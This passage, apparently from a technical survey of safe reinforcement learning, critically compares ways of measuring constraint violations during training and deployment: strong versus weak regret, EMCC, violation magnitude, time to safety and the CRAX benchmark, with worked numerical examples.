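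In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) gave the first positive answer for an efficient primal-dual method. They damp the oscillation by rewarding the agent for keeping some randomness in its policy and by shrinking λ slightly at every update, so that old excesses affect it less over time. Their proof assumes Slater's condition, which means that some policy stays strictly below the limit. The strong sum then grows no faster than about *K*^0.93, which is barely sublinear. At this rate, halving the average excess takes about 20,000 times as many episodes.

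A strong bound still limits the number of episodes with large violations. If the strong sum is 500, at most 50 episodes can have exceeded the limit by 10 or more. A weak bound allows half of all episodes to exceed it by that much, however long training runs.

Müller and colleagues also ran simulations on a small random problem. The ordinary primal-dual method had lower weak regret than the damped version, but it kept breaking the limit indefinitely, while the damped version's swings died down. Changing the step size made the ordinary method swing faster or slower but didn't make the swings smaller. The researchers set reward and safety against each other because most randomly drawn constraints are easy to satisfy. They also tuned the settings by experiment, because the theorem's settings help only after very many episodes. The simulations show that cancellation can happen, but they don't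 show how common it is or test the exact method in the theorem.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, improved the rate for the strong sum to √*K*, the same as for linear programming. Their λ is 0 if an optimistic estimate puts the current policy within the limit and (*L* + 1)/ρ otherwise, where *L* is the number of steps per episode and ρ is the margin by which the safest policy satisfies the limit. With 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 and a safest policy that reaches 5, the margin is 20 and the high value is about 50. A penalty this large ensures that no unsafe policy can score better than the best safe one. Because λ no longer accumulates past excesses, it can't overshoot as it does in the table.

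The drawback is that the designer has to supply ρ. Several of the same researchers had called an assumption of this kind "extremely unreasonable in practice" in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi and colleagues, 2024), because a learner usually doesn't know how large the margin is. The theorem of Müller and colleagues has the same problem, since its step size also depends on the margin.

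Liu and colleagues set a stricter requirement of no violation in any episode. An agent can't meet it by trial and error alone, so they give the agent a policy known to be strictly safe, along with that policy's expected cost. If the limit is 25 and the safe policy has an expected cost of 5, the agent uses only the safe policy until a pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below 15, the midpoint between the two. After that, it may use any policy whose pessimistic cost estimate is at most 25, and it picks the one with the most promising reward. With high probability, every policy it uses stays within the limit, and its reward regret still grows at the rate √*K*.

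The bound on reward regret under zero violation depends on how safe the starting policy is. Its main term is inversely proportional to the margin between the starting policy's expected cost and the limit. With a limit of 25, a starting policy with an expected cost of 24 makes this term 20 times larger than one with an expected cost of 5. Standing still may be a good starting policy for a wheeled robot, but an aircraft in flight has no such easy option. "Zero violation" refers to the expected cost of each policy, so it still permits unsafe steps up to the limit.

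For an agent that knows only the cost of some safe policy and not the policy itself, Liu and colleagues offer a Lagrangian method with "bounded" violation, which means that the total doesn't grow with *K*. This is a stronger bound than √*K* in terms of growth, but it applies to a weak sum, which is set to 0 if the total is negative. The method aims below the limit by a margin that shrinks over time, and the later, overcautious episodes cancel the early violations. Liu and colleagues' comparison table lists the results for all four of Efroni and colleagues' algorithms as √*K* in the same column, without showing that two are strong and two are weak, so a reader could easily take them for equivalent guarantees.

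*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) also uses a shrinking safety margin, but reports a nearly constant strong sum. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) still uses a weak bound. It deals with larger problems that have a simple underlying structure, and it bounds what it calls soft violation, which is again the weak sum with negative values set to 0.

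### The policy that people deploy

All these sums concern training. Suppose a designer stops after the 100 alternating episodes and has to choose a policy to deploy. The last policy has an expected cost of 15. If training had stopped one episode earlier, the last policy would have had an expected cost of 35, and the weak sum would have been only 10.

The designer could instead pick one of the 100 policies at random and keep it. The expected cost before the draw is 25, but half the time the chosen policy has a cost of 35 in every episode from then on.

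A third option is a mixture, which draws a new policy from the 100 before each episode. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) uses the fact that a mixture's expected cost equals the average of its policies' expected costs. The mixture's average excess is therefore the weak sum divided by *K*, so a weak bound does limit this excess. In this example the mixture meets the limit on average, though half of its episodes still use a policy that costs 35.

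Kitamura and colleagues also consider mixtures of policies impractical in deep reinforcement learning, where each policy is a large neural network. A designer would have to store thousands of networks, and averaging their parameters into one network would not generally produce the same behaviour as switching between them.

A strong bound gives more protection to someone who picks a past policy at random. If the strong sum is 50 after 100 episodes, at most 5 of the 100 policies can exceed the limit by 10 or more, so the chance of drawing one is at most 5%. But the bound doesn't protect someone who deploys the last policy. An agent could exceed the limit by 10 in every episode whose number is a square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and meet it in all the others. After 10,000 episodes its strong sum would be 1,000, an average of 0.1 per episode, and the sum would grow only as fast as √*K*. But 10,000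 is a square, so the last policy would exceed the limit by 10.

To rule this out, theorists prove last-iterate convergence, which means that the current policy's excess approaches zero and its return approaches that of the best safe policy as training continues. Müller and colleagues proved this for their damped method when the agent can evaluate each policy exactly. The number of updates in their theorem grows as ε^−10, where ε is the permitted error, so dividing ε by ten multiplies that number by ten billion.

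Müller and colleagues add that their proof also covers an agent that has to learn about its environment, but Kitamura and colleagues list the method as lacking last-iterate convergence. The disagreement seems to come from the length of training. Müller and colleagues choose their settings for a planned number of episodes, so a longer planned run ends closer to the best safe policy, but a single run that continues indefinitely keeps a small bias from the damping. Kitamura and colleagues reduce the damping during training, so their method doesn't need a planned number of episodes.

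Their guarantee is called uniform-PAC, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An ordinary PAC guarantee fixes an acceptable error in advance, say an excess of 1, and with high probability limits the number of episodes that exceed it. An agent with this guarantee could still exceed the cost limit by 0.5 forever. A uniform-PAC guarantee limits the number of bad episodes for every error size at once, in the same run. Excesses of any given size must eventually stop, so the policies converge. The agent that fails in every square-numbered episode breaks the uniform-PAC guarantee because it exceeds the limit by 10 infinitely often.

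Uniform-PAC also implies a sublinear strong sum, which here grows at the rate *K*^(6/7), or about *K*^0.86. The guarantee is very loose in practice because the limit on bad episodes includes the number of steps per episode raised to the 25th power. In Kitamura and colleagues' experiment, with 30 states and 10 steps per episode, that factor alone is 10^25. Their method converged quickly while the ordinary primal-dual method oscillated, but they had scaled down every method's exploration bonuses by a factor of 1,000 to see results sooner. They plotted a single run but reported similar results with other seeds.

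A uniform-PAC guarantee limits how many bad episodes occur but not when they occur, so one could still come just before the designer stops training. The designer would still need to test the final policy.

Exploration creates another gap between training and deployment. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* distinguishes the policy the algorithm returns from the one it runs during training, which sometimes picks a random action. If 1% of actions are random and the discount factor is 0.99, the two policies' expected discounted costs can differ by up to 2 per episode, out of a maximum of 100. A bound for one policy therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other.

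Guarantees for the final policy were still uncommon in 2026. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that most guarantees for primal-dual methods cover averages, mixtures or weak regret, and aims to prove one for the final policy, which is the one people deploy. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) addresses the same problem for both dual and primal-dual methods.

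### When cancellation is legitimate

Stradi and colleagues object to the weak sum because a self-driving car can't make up for past crashes by being overly safe in later episodes. Germano and colleagues defend it for a different kind of constraint. An advertiser with a fixed campaign budget can spend more than the daily average on Monday and make up for it by spending less on Tuesday. The strong sum would be misleading here. If the budget averages 25 a day and spending alternates between 35 and 15, the strong sum is 500 after 100 days, even though the advertiser is exactly on budget.

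The same reasoning applies to a factory's annual energy allowance, or to its carbon dioxide emissions, because an extra tonne one week and a tonne less the next leave practically the same amount in the atmosphere as steady emissions would. It doesn't apply to toxic discharges into a river, where one concentrated release can kill fish that a month of clean water won't bring back. Letting safe episodes cancel unsafe ones is justified only if harm depends on the total alone and a saving in one episode offsets the excess in another. The second condition fails if a factory pollutes one town and spares another.

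Timing can matter even for a true budget. Efroni and colleagues note that in their setting, learning doesn't stop when the agent uses up a fixed budget. The weak sum can therefore end at 0 even if the agent was far over budget halfway through. That may be fine for an annual emissions cap, but not for a battery, which can't supply energy it hasn't yet received.

Germano and colleagues prove weak bounds that grow as √*K* over *K* episodes if the margin ρ is large enough, and as *K*^(3/4) otherwise. With a single constraint, even the largest possible margin is too small for the √*K* rate unless there are at least 160,000 episodes. If the constraints can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, no method can guarantee that both regret and weak violation are sublinear. In that case, their algorithm keeps the violation sublinear but guarantees only a fraction ρ/(*L* + ρ) of the best reward,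 up to a sublinear loss, where *L* is the number of steps per episode. With a margin of 20 and episodes of 1,000 steps, that fraction is about 2%.

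## Equal violation counts, different danger: measuring duration and size

Suppose two robots each spend 20 of an episode's 1,000 steps in a danger zone. One clips the edge 20 times, for one step each time. The other drives in and stays for 20 steps. Both have an episode cost of 20, and so the same cost rate and excess cost, because these measures add up costs regardless of order. If the zone is a hot surface, the robot that stays may burn out its motors, while the one that clips the edge hardly warms up.

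Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a score for the length of unsafe runs. They argue that one long violation does more harm than a few brief ones. They also think brief crossings are more useful for learning, because the agent can learn from them where the boundary lies but learns little from steps deep inside the unsafe area.

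### The longest unsafe run

A trajectory is the record of one episode, or part of one. During training, the agent collects a batch *D* of trajectories, updates its policy and collects the next batch. If $m_\tau$ is the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in trajectory τ, and $l_\tau$ is the trajectory's length, then

$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\qquad\qquad \text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{MCC}_D\big]$$

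For example, suppose a batch has three 50-step episodes whose longest unsafe runs last 5, 2 and 20 steps. Dividing by 50 gives 0.1, 0.04 and 0.4, and the batch's score is the largest of these, 0.4. If the next two batches score 0.1 each, the EMCC is the average of the three batch scores, 0.2.

Eckel and colleagues calculate the score separately for each third of training. Safe behaviour late in training therefore can't dilute a dangerous start, as it can with the cost rate.

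They can also average only the worst batches, as conditional value at risk does. Suppose 90 batches score 0.1 and 10 score 0.6. The ordinary average is 0.15, but the average of the worst tenth is 0.6. Their results on Safety-Gymnasium tasks use the worst tenth, so a score of 0.8 means that the worst batches contained an episode that was unsafe for an unbroken stretch of about 80% of its length, not that a typical episode was.

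The EMCC score depends only on the longest unsafe run. An episode with four separate unsafe runs of 10 steps scores the same as an episode with one, and a single safe step in the middle of a long run roughly halves the score. Duration also suits some hazards better than others. A vase breaks at the first touch, so a robot that bumps into 20 vases for one step each does more damage than a robot that leans on one vase for 20 steps, but EMCC gives the first robot a score 20 times lower.

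### Same cost rate, longer runs

To test the score, Eckel and colleagues built a small environment called Circle2D. The agent starts to the right of a circular danger zone and earns more reward the closer it gets to the zone's centre. A safe corridor cut into the left side leads towards the centre, so the best safe route goes round the zone to the corridor. In the hardest version, Circle2D-3, the zone has several other cutouts, which are safe places to stop but bring less reward than the corridor. Episodes last at most 50 steps and the cost limit is 5.

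They compared five methods, each trained for 1 million steps with three seeds. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian are on-policy methods, which learn only from episodes produced by the current policy. The other three are off-policy methods, which also learn from stored episodes, and all three build on the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm. SAC-Lagrangian adds the usual adjustable penalty. SAC-LB replaces that penalty with a barrier that grows steeper near the limit. WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes instead of the overall average.

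The results for Circle2D-3 were:

| Method | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Cost rate | Final episode cost (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 9.00 |
| CPO | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 8.28 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 6.29 |
| WCSAC | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAC-LB | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0 |

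CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, so each took about 110,000 unsafe steps. But in the last third of training, CPO scored 0.20 and WCSAC 0.50, which correspond to unbroken runs of 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a 50-step episode. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely, and that the cost rate alone is too simple a measure.

In 100 test episodes after training, however, CPO's average cost was 8.28, well over the limit, while WCSAC's was almost zero. These findings can both be true if WCSAC usually stayed out of the zone but occasionally went deep into it while exploring. WCSAC is the better choice for training in a simulator, but CPO's shorter runs might matter more on a real machine that overheats.

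Ranking the five methods by EMCC in the last third of training exactly reverses their ranking by final cost. TRPO-Lagrangian shows why a low EMCC can be misleading. It had settled on the shortest way to the centre, straight through the danger zone. Its final cost was 9 steps per episode, and an unbroken run of 9 steps out of 50 gives 0.18, close to its score of 0.19. It had the highest cost rate of the five methods but the lowest EMCC in the last two thirds of training, because its route was short and it had stopped trying others.

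Eckel and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the curve of average episode cost. If EMCC is low and steady while the cost stays above the limit, the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy. That advice works here, but the danger shows up in the cost curve, while EMCC shows only that each violation was short.

### More unsafe steps, lower score

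The disagreement is sharper in SafetyPointCircle1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which the Point robot earns reward by driving in a circle and incurs a cost when it leaves a permitted area. The limit is 25, each method trained for 10 million steps, and the EMCC scores are averages over the worst tenth of batches:

| Method | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Cost rate | Final episode cost (limit 25) |
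|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 74.73 |
| CPO | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 13.23 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 182.4 |

SAC-Lagrangian took about 3.3 million unsafe steps and TRPO-Lagrangian about 1.7 million, but SAC-Lagrangian has the lower EMCC in every third. One likely reason is that a robot that drives full circles leaves the permitted area and returns on every lap, so its unsafe steps come in many runs of moderate length. SAC-Lagrangian's reward, almost three times that of TRPO-Lagrangian, fits this explanation.

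Eckel and colleagues take the result as evidence that TRPO-Lagrangian's exploration was more dangerous than its cost curve suggests. This interpretation is reasonable if the harm comes from staying outside too long, as it might for a robot that loses radio contact. But if every step outside carries the same risk, SAC-Lagrangian was about twice as dangerous.

CPO's results make EMCC harder to defend as a general measure of safety. CPO had the lowest cost rate of the five methods and was the only one whose final policy met the limit. Yet SAC-Lagrangian, which ended with a cost more than seven times the limit, had a lower EMCC in the last two thirds of training. A designer who chose by EMCC in those two thirds would therefore pick SAC-Lagrangian over CPO.

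### Episodes that end early

Some tasks lack Safety Gym's fixed episode length. In SafetyHopperVelocity, a one-legged robot earns reward for hopping forward and incurs a cost when it goes too fast, and the episode ends early if it falls. The fall itself has no cost and prevents any further cost in that episode.

Suppose one robot goes too fast for 20 consecutive steps and falls after 25 steps. Its episode cost is 20, which is within the cost limit of 25. A second robot stays upright for all 1,000 steps but goes too fast for 200 of them in a row, so its episode cost is 200. By episode cost, the first robot is ten times safer, but it speeds for 80% of its steps, compared with 20% for the second. If it repeated this episode over 1,000 steps of training, it would fall 40 times and take 800 unsafe steps.

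EMCC corrects for this by dividing each run by the length of the trajectory, which gives 0.8 for the robot that falls and 0.2 for the other. Eckel and colleagues found a real case in the first third of training, when TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower average episode cost than SAC-LB but much shorter episodes and a higher EMCC (0.85 against 0.76).

This is good evidence against comparing raw episode costs when episodes differ in length, but it doesn't show that EMCC is needed, because any per-step measure avoids the problem. In the two-robot example, the cost rates are also 0.8 and 0.2, so a cost rate for each third of training would have identified the reckless robot just as well.

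Any safety advantage SAC-LB had was also limited to the start of training, and it was far more dangerous afterwards. In the middle third, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.46 and SAC-LB 0.84, and in the last third they scored 0.24 and 0.90. Their cost rates over all of training were 0.17 and 0.73.

Dividing by episode length can also give short and long violations the same score. An episode with 8 consecutive unsafe steps out of 10 scores 0.8, as does one with 800 consecutive unsafe steps out of 1,000. If the hazard is heat, 800 steps may be disastrous, while 8 may be harmless. Only the highest score in each batch counts, so one very short episode can determine the result for the whole batch.

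### Three seeds and unequal batches

Each of these results is an average over only three seeds, and the tables of EMCC scores don't show how much the scores varied between seeds. The difference between 0.20 and 0.50 in Circle2D-3 is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between 0.85 and 0.76 in the Hopper task could easily be chance. Eckel and colleagues call the Hopper difference substantial, which seems too strong.

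The average cost of three runs can also be far from the cost of any single run. Eckel and colleagues report that in Circle2D-2, some SAC-Lagrangian runs ignored the danger zone while others found a safe place to stop, with a cost of 0. The average final cost was 6.32, which is roughly what two runs with a cost of about 9 and one with a cost of 0 would give.

Batch size is a less obvious problem. The on-policy methods collected 10 episodes per batch, or 20 in SafetyPointCircle1, while the off-policy methods collected one. EMCC takes the highest score in each batch, and the highest of 20 scores will usually exceed the score of a single episode, even if the agents behave identically.

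Suppose two agents both score 0.1 in 99% of their episodes and 0.5 in the remaining 1%, and EMCC averages the worst tenth of batches. With one episode per batch, only one in ten of those worst batches contains a bad episode, so the EMCC is 0.14. With 10 episodes per batch, nearly 10% of all batches contain a bad episode, and the EMCC rises to 0.48. With 20 episodes per batch, it is 0.50. One agent can therefore look more than three times as dangerous as the other just because its batches are larger.

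This bias is inferred from the paper's settings; Eckel and colleagues did not measure it. If the inference is right, the larger batches would have raised CPO's score in Circle2D-3, so the finding that CPO still scored lower than WCSAC becomes more convincing. But larger batches may have inflated TRPO-Lagrangian's score relative to SAC-Lagrangian's in SafetyPointCircle1 and to SAC-LB's in the Hopper task. Grouping the off-policy episodes into batches of the same size before taking the maximum would settle the question.

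Unequal batches can't explain changes within one method over time. Eckel and colleagues found that the scores of on-policy methods generally fell during training, which suggests that the most dangerous exploration came early. One exception was TRPO-Lagrangian in Point's goal task, where the score rose from 0.34 to 0.39. The off-policy methods showed no clear trend, and some got worse, such as SAC-Lagrangian in the Hopper task, where the score rose from 0.61 to 0.97.

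### The average size of a violation

Violations can differ in size as well as duration. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also measures how far each violation exceeds the limit. Its method adjusts the penalty in a Lagrangian method using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from control engineering that continually estimates what is disturbing the cost and corrects for it. The method also lowers the target gradually, from the agent's initial cost to the real limit, so that the penalty doesn't jump at the start and then overshoot.

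Zhang and colleagues report the violation rate during training together with the "violation magnitude", which they define as the average excess cost of the violating episodes:

$$\text{magnitude}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{violations}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{violations}}}(C_i-d)$$

Here $C_i$ is the cost of the *i*-th violating episode. The average excludes episodes within the limit, so a method can get a worse magnitude by removing its mildest violations.

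Suppose four episodes out of ten exceed the limit, by 2, 2, 2 and 20. The violation rate is 40% and the magnitude, the average excess across violating episodes, is 6.5. A better method prevents the three mild violations and leaves the severe one unchanged. The rate falls to 10% and the total excess falls from 26 to 20, but the magnitude rises to 20 even though no episode got worse.

The paper's results for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, show the same pattern. With TRPO as the underlying method, replacing the PID penalty with ADRC cut the violation rate in training from 35.43% to 11.30%, but the magnitude rose from 1.78 to 2.44. Multiplying each rate by its magnitude gives the average excess over all episodes, which fell from about 0.63 to 0.28. These figures are consistent with ADRC preventing violations that averaged about 1.5 over the limit and leaving the others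 unchanged. In tests after training, the rate fell from 39.79% to 12.07% and the magnitude rose from 6.23 to 11.35.

That favourable reading assumes that the published magnitudes follow the definition, and some don't seem to. When TRPO-Lagrangian trained the Racecar robot to press buttons, 87.31% of episodes exceeded the limit of 25, with a magnitude of 33.07. Episodes within the limit cost at most 25, so under the definition the average cost over all episodes could be at most 25 + 0.8731 × 33.07, or about 53.9. The paper gives 57.34. That average would be possible if the magnitude were the excess averaged over all episodes, including the safe ones.

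If the Swimmer magnitudes are also averages over all episodes, the conclusion reverses. ADRC would then have raised the average excess from 1.78 to 2.44 while cutting the number of episodes with violations to a third, making violations about four times as severe on average. The average cost fell from 22.48 to 20.82 under either reading, but this doesn't show which one is correct, because the average also includes the costs of safe episodes.

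The same paper also compares two methods on a Hopper task with a speed limit. IPO exceeded the limit in 52% of training episodes and PDO, a Lagrangian method, in only 28%. But PDO's average excess was larger, whether or not the average includes safe episodes. Its magnitude was 8.42, and IPO's was 1.68. If small excesses do no harm and large ones do, IPO was the safer method to train, although only three seeds support the comparison.

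### How long a method takes to recover

EMCC measures how long a violation lasts within an episode, but a method can also stay over the cost limit for a long stretch of training. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) measure how quickly a method gets back under the limit. Their method, constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO), adds a correction to the usual Lagrangian penalty whenever the cost is over the limit. The correction is stronger where changes to the policy have little effect on the cost, and weaker where a small change has a large effect and could overshoot.

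They divided 10 million training steps into 500 epochs of 20,000 steps, and called an epoch unsafe if its average episode cost exceeded 25. Their "time to safety" is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit. They also record how much of its reward the agent keeps during the recovery, so a method can't score well overall just by making the robot stand still.

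With Ant, a four-legged robot that has to run without exceeding a speed limit, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian had almost the same number of violations, averaging 122.6 and 122.0 over five seeds. But CSPO took an average of 5.2 epochs (about 100,000 steps) to return to safety, while PPO-Lagrangian took 14.0 (about 280,000 steps).

The equal counts must be of unsafe epochs rather than separate violations, since 122 violations lasting 14 epochs each would take over 1,700 epochs. Both methods therefore spent about the same total time over the limit, so CSPO is not as clear a winner as the equal counts suggest. If the two measures cover roughly the same period, CSPO had about 24 short violations and PPO-Lagrangian about 9 long ones. CSPO's pattern is better if harm builds up during a long violation and fades between violations. Fewer, longer violations could be preferable if each new one brings a fresh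 danger, such as a period of relearning in which the robot often falls.

Faster recovery can even go with more time over the limit. On a humanoid robot task, CUP had 36 unsafe epochs and took 6.3 epochs to recover, while CSPO had 101 and took 4.9. APPO, another method that strengthens the usual penalty, recovered fastest, in 4.2 epochs, but had 135 unsafe epochs. Ranking the three methods by recovery time therefore reverses their ranking by unsafe epochs. The two measures agree better on most of the nine tasks. On Hopper, for instance, CSPO had both the fewest unsafe epochs (13) and the shortest recovery (2.3 epochs).

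An average recovery time also needs a rule for violations that are still going on when training stops, since these have no end point to measure. Leaving them out of the average would make methods that fail to recover look better than they are.

Time to safety can miss the long runs of dangerous steps that EMCC detects, because it classes each epoch as safe or unsafe by its average cost. With episodes of 1,000 steps, an epoch contains 20 episodes. If the robot spends 500 consecutive steps in danger in one episode and none in the other 19, the average cost is 25 and the epoch counts as safe. There is then no unsafe epoch to recover from, although a batch made up of those 20 episodes would have an MCC of 0.5.

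Belouadah and colleagues also report violation frequency, the share of epochs that are unsafe, but they start counting only after 30% of training. In a run of 500 epochs, the first 150 don't count. A method that is over the limit in all of those 150 epochs and never again has a violation frequency of 0. Another method with only 35 unsafe epochs, all in the remaining 350, has a frequency of 10%.

Such a window is useful because most methods start with an unsafe policy, and leaving out the initial period makes it easier to see which ones keep going back over the limit later, the fault CSPO is meant to correct. But Belouadah and colleagues say the measure shows how often violations occur "throughout training", which it can't do when it leaves out the start. The missing period may also be the most dangerous. In SafetyPointCircle1, all five methods that Eckel and colleagues tested had their highest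 EMCC in the first third of training, and a window that opens at 30% would leave out nine-tenths of that third.

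## CRAX: methods that end equally safe after different training

CSPO's measuring window leaves out the start of training, when agents tend to be most dangerous, and a final test leaves out training altogether. *CRAX*, a benchmark from June 2026, shows how much a final test can miss. On one of its tasks, four methods all ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training, one by more than the limit on average.

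CRAX simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. Its developers ran their whole evaluation on one chip in two weeks and estimate that the same work would take close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. This speed let them train each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds, while many earlier studies used 10 million steps and three seeds.

The eight tasks each have three levels of difficulty. The Point robot has to reach goals, drive in circles or push a block. A humanoid has to move forward under a speed limit in one task and under a low ceiling in another. A two-legged walker has to step around danger zones, a six-legged robot has to walk without putting certain feet down, and a robot arm has to reach a target without touching hazards. The cost limit is always 25 per episode. After training, the developers run 128 test episodes and call a method safe on a task if its average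 cost is below the limit.

They compared plain PPO, which ignores cost, with seven safe-learning methods. Two of these are PPO-Lagrangian and its version with PID control. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward. PPOSauté shows the agent how much of its cost budget is left. P3O keeps raising a penalty while the agent is over the limit. FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy and bounds the policy's expected cost. CRPO works on reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and on cost when it isn't.

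### Overshoot during training

The developers measure safety during training with cumulative violation:

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,T}\int_{0}^{T}\max\big(\hat{C}(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt$$

Here $\hat{C}(t)$ is the average episode cost after *t* training steps, *T* is the total number of steps and *d* is the limit. The score is the average overshoot as a fraction of the limit. With a limit of 25, a score of 0.5 means the overshoot averaged 12.5 over all of training. As in the strong sum, safe periods can't offset unsafe ones.

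The score doesn't show when the overshoot happened. An agent scores 1 whether its cost is 50 throughout training or 275 for the first tenth of training and within the limit from then on.

The developers plotted this score for four methods at the easiest level. On Humanoid Velocity, the task with the speed limit, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Final episode cost (limit 25) | Final reward | Over the limit in training? |
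|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.0 | 2,442.8 | Yes |
| PPO with PID control | 14.3 | 2,416.0 | Yes |
| P3O | 19.3 | 1,625.6 | Yes, by more than 25 on average |
| FOCOPS | 3.1 | 228.3 | No |

All four methods pass the final test, but P3O's average overshoot during training was larger than the cost limit itself. A full episode of this task lasts 2,000 steps, so 500 million steps contain at least 250,000 episodes, and P3O's excess cost adds up to more than 6 million.

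FOCOPS has a clean safety record because it barely learned the task. Its reward is less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's, and its humanoid hardly moves, so it can't exceed the speed limit.

P3O's violations came with fast learning. The developers measure speed by reward efficiency, which is the average reward over training divided by the best final reward that any safe-learning method reached on that task. P3O had the highest average efficiency, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the PID version. It also had the highest cumulative violation on five of the eight tasks. On two others, no method ever exceeded the limit, so all of them scored 0, and on Point Circle another method's violation was higher. Someone training in a simulator could reasonably accept more violations in return for faster learning, but someone training a real humanoid probably couldn't.

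The two Lagrangian methods differ less, but the PID version violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either violated it. Its smoother penalty should have this effect, and most of the benefit does not show up in the final costs.

Exceeding the limit by half means different things in different tasks because episode lengths differ. The developers say that cumulative violation is directly comparable between tasks, since the limit is always 25, but episodes last 200 steps for the robot arm and 2,000 for Humanoid Velocity. If each unsafe step counts as 1, a limit of 25 allows the arm to be in danger for 12.5% of an episode and the humanoid for only 1.25%.

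### Test episodes or training episodes?

Cumulative violation measures the harm done in training only if its cost curves record what the agent did in training. The paper is inconsistent on whether they do. It defines the metric using the "evaluated" episode cost, which suggests separate test episodes at intervals. But according to its appendix on settings, the reported costs come from the training runs themselves, logged every million steps.

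The difference could be large, because a test can leave out the random part of the agent's actions. Suppose an agent's policy would incur a cost of 15 per episode without randomness, and the randomness adds another 20. The cost in training is then 35, which is 10 over the limit, but the tests measure 15, so the cumulative violation is recorded as 0. Tests every million steps would also sample only 500 moments in the run.

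If the curves do come from the training runs, they include the random actions, and the score is much closer to a true record of the excess. But it would still be based on averages, which can hide a single very unsafe episode.

### Limits that do not bind

A safety score is informative only if an agent that ignores safety would do worse. On two tasks at the easiest level, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, plain PPO, which ignores safety, ended with costs of 20.2 and 15.0, both within the limit. All seven safe-learning methods also passed both tasks, but these results can't show whether the methods made the agent safer, because PPO passed without them.

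The summary scores still include these passes. Plain PPO counts as safe on 25% of the easiest tasks, and these two tasks account for all of that 25%. Without them, PPOSauté drops from passing three of eight tasks to passing one of six, and P3O drops from five of eight to three of six.

The benchmark also awards a win to the method with the highest reward among those that stay within the limit. Over all three levels, plain PPO and PPO-Lagrangian have two wins each. Plain PPO won Humanoid Height at level 1 and Walker Pathway at level 2, where its cost was 21.8. In both cases, it met the limit without being trained to do so.

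Whether a limit binds depends on the learning method, the task and its difficulty. When the developers trained an unconstrained SAC agent on the easiest version of Humanoid Height, it exceeded the limit that PPO had stayed within. At level 3, the ceiling is lower, PPO's cost rises to 53.8, and PPO fails all eight tasks. A benchmark can guard against slack limits by always reporting an unconstrained agent's cost next to the others, as CRAX does, and by excluding any task that this agent passes from the safety score, which CRAX doesn't do.

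### How many seeds?

To find how many seeds a comparison needs, the developers trained all eight methods with 20 seeds on the easiest version of each task. For each number of seeds, they calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true mean in 95% of such experiments. They expressed half the interval's width as a percentage of the mean.

Averaged over tasks, methods, reward and cost, the figure was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Each seed beyond five lowered it only a little. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but still around 30% on the three hardest tasks, where an agent sometimes fails to learn anything useful and lowers the average.

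For a method with an average cost of 20, these percentages give an interval of 12 to 28 with three seeds, so the method could be over the limit. With five seeds, the interval is 15.6 to 24.4, just narrow enough to call the method safe.

A narrow interval can also occur by chance. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 did not. The three-seed results alone could not have revealed this. The 2019 Safety Gym comparison and the EMCC scores both use three seeds. CRAX's percentages don't apply directly to other tasks, but they are a good reason to distrust small differences in those results.

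Even ten seeds are too few to determine some of the winners in CRAX. On Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest reward of the safe-learning methods, 37.2, but did not win because its cost was 25.1. PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. An interval of 5% either way on a cost of 25 is about 1.25 either way, roughly six times the 0.2 difference in cost that decided the winner.

### One setting, a different winner

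More seeds reduce the influence of chance, but not of the choice of settings. PPO has a setting called the clip, which limits how far one round of updates can change the probability of an action. With a clip of 0.3, raising an action's probability beyond 1.3 times its previous value doesn't improve the training objective any further. With a clip of 0.1, the threshold is 1.1 times. All the methods in CRAX's comparison of shared settings use the clip except FOCOPS.

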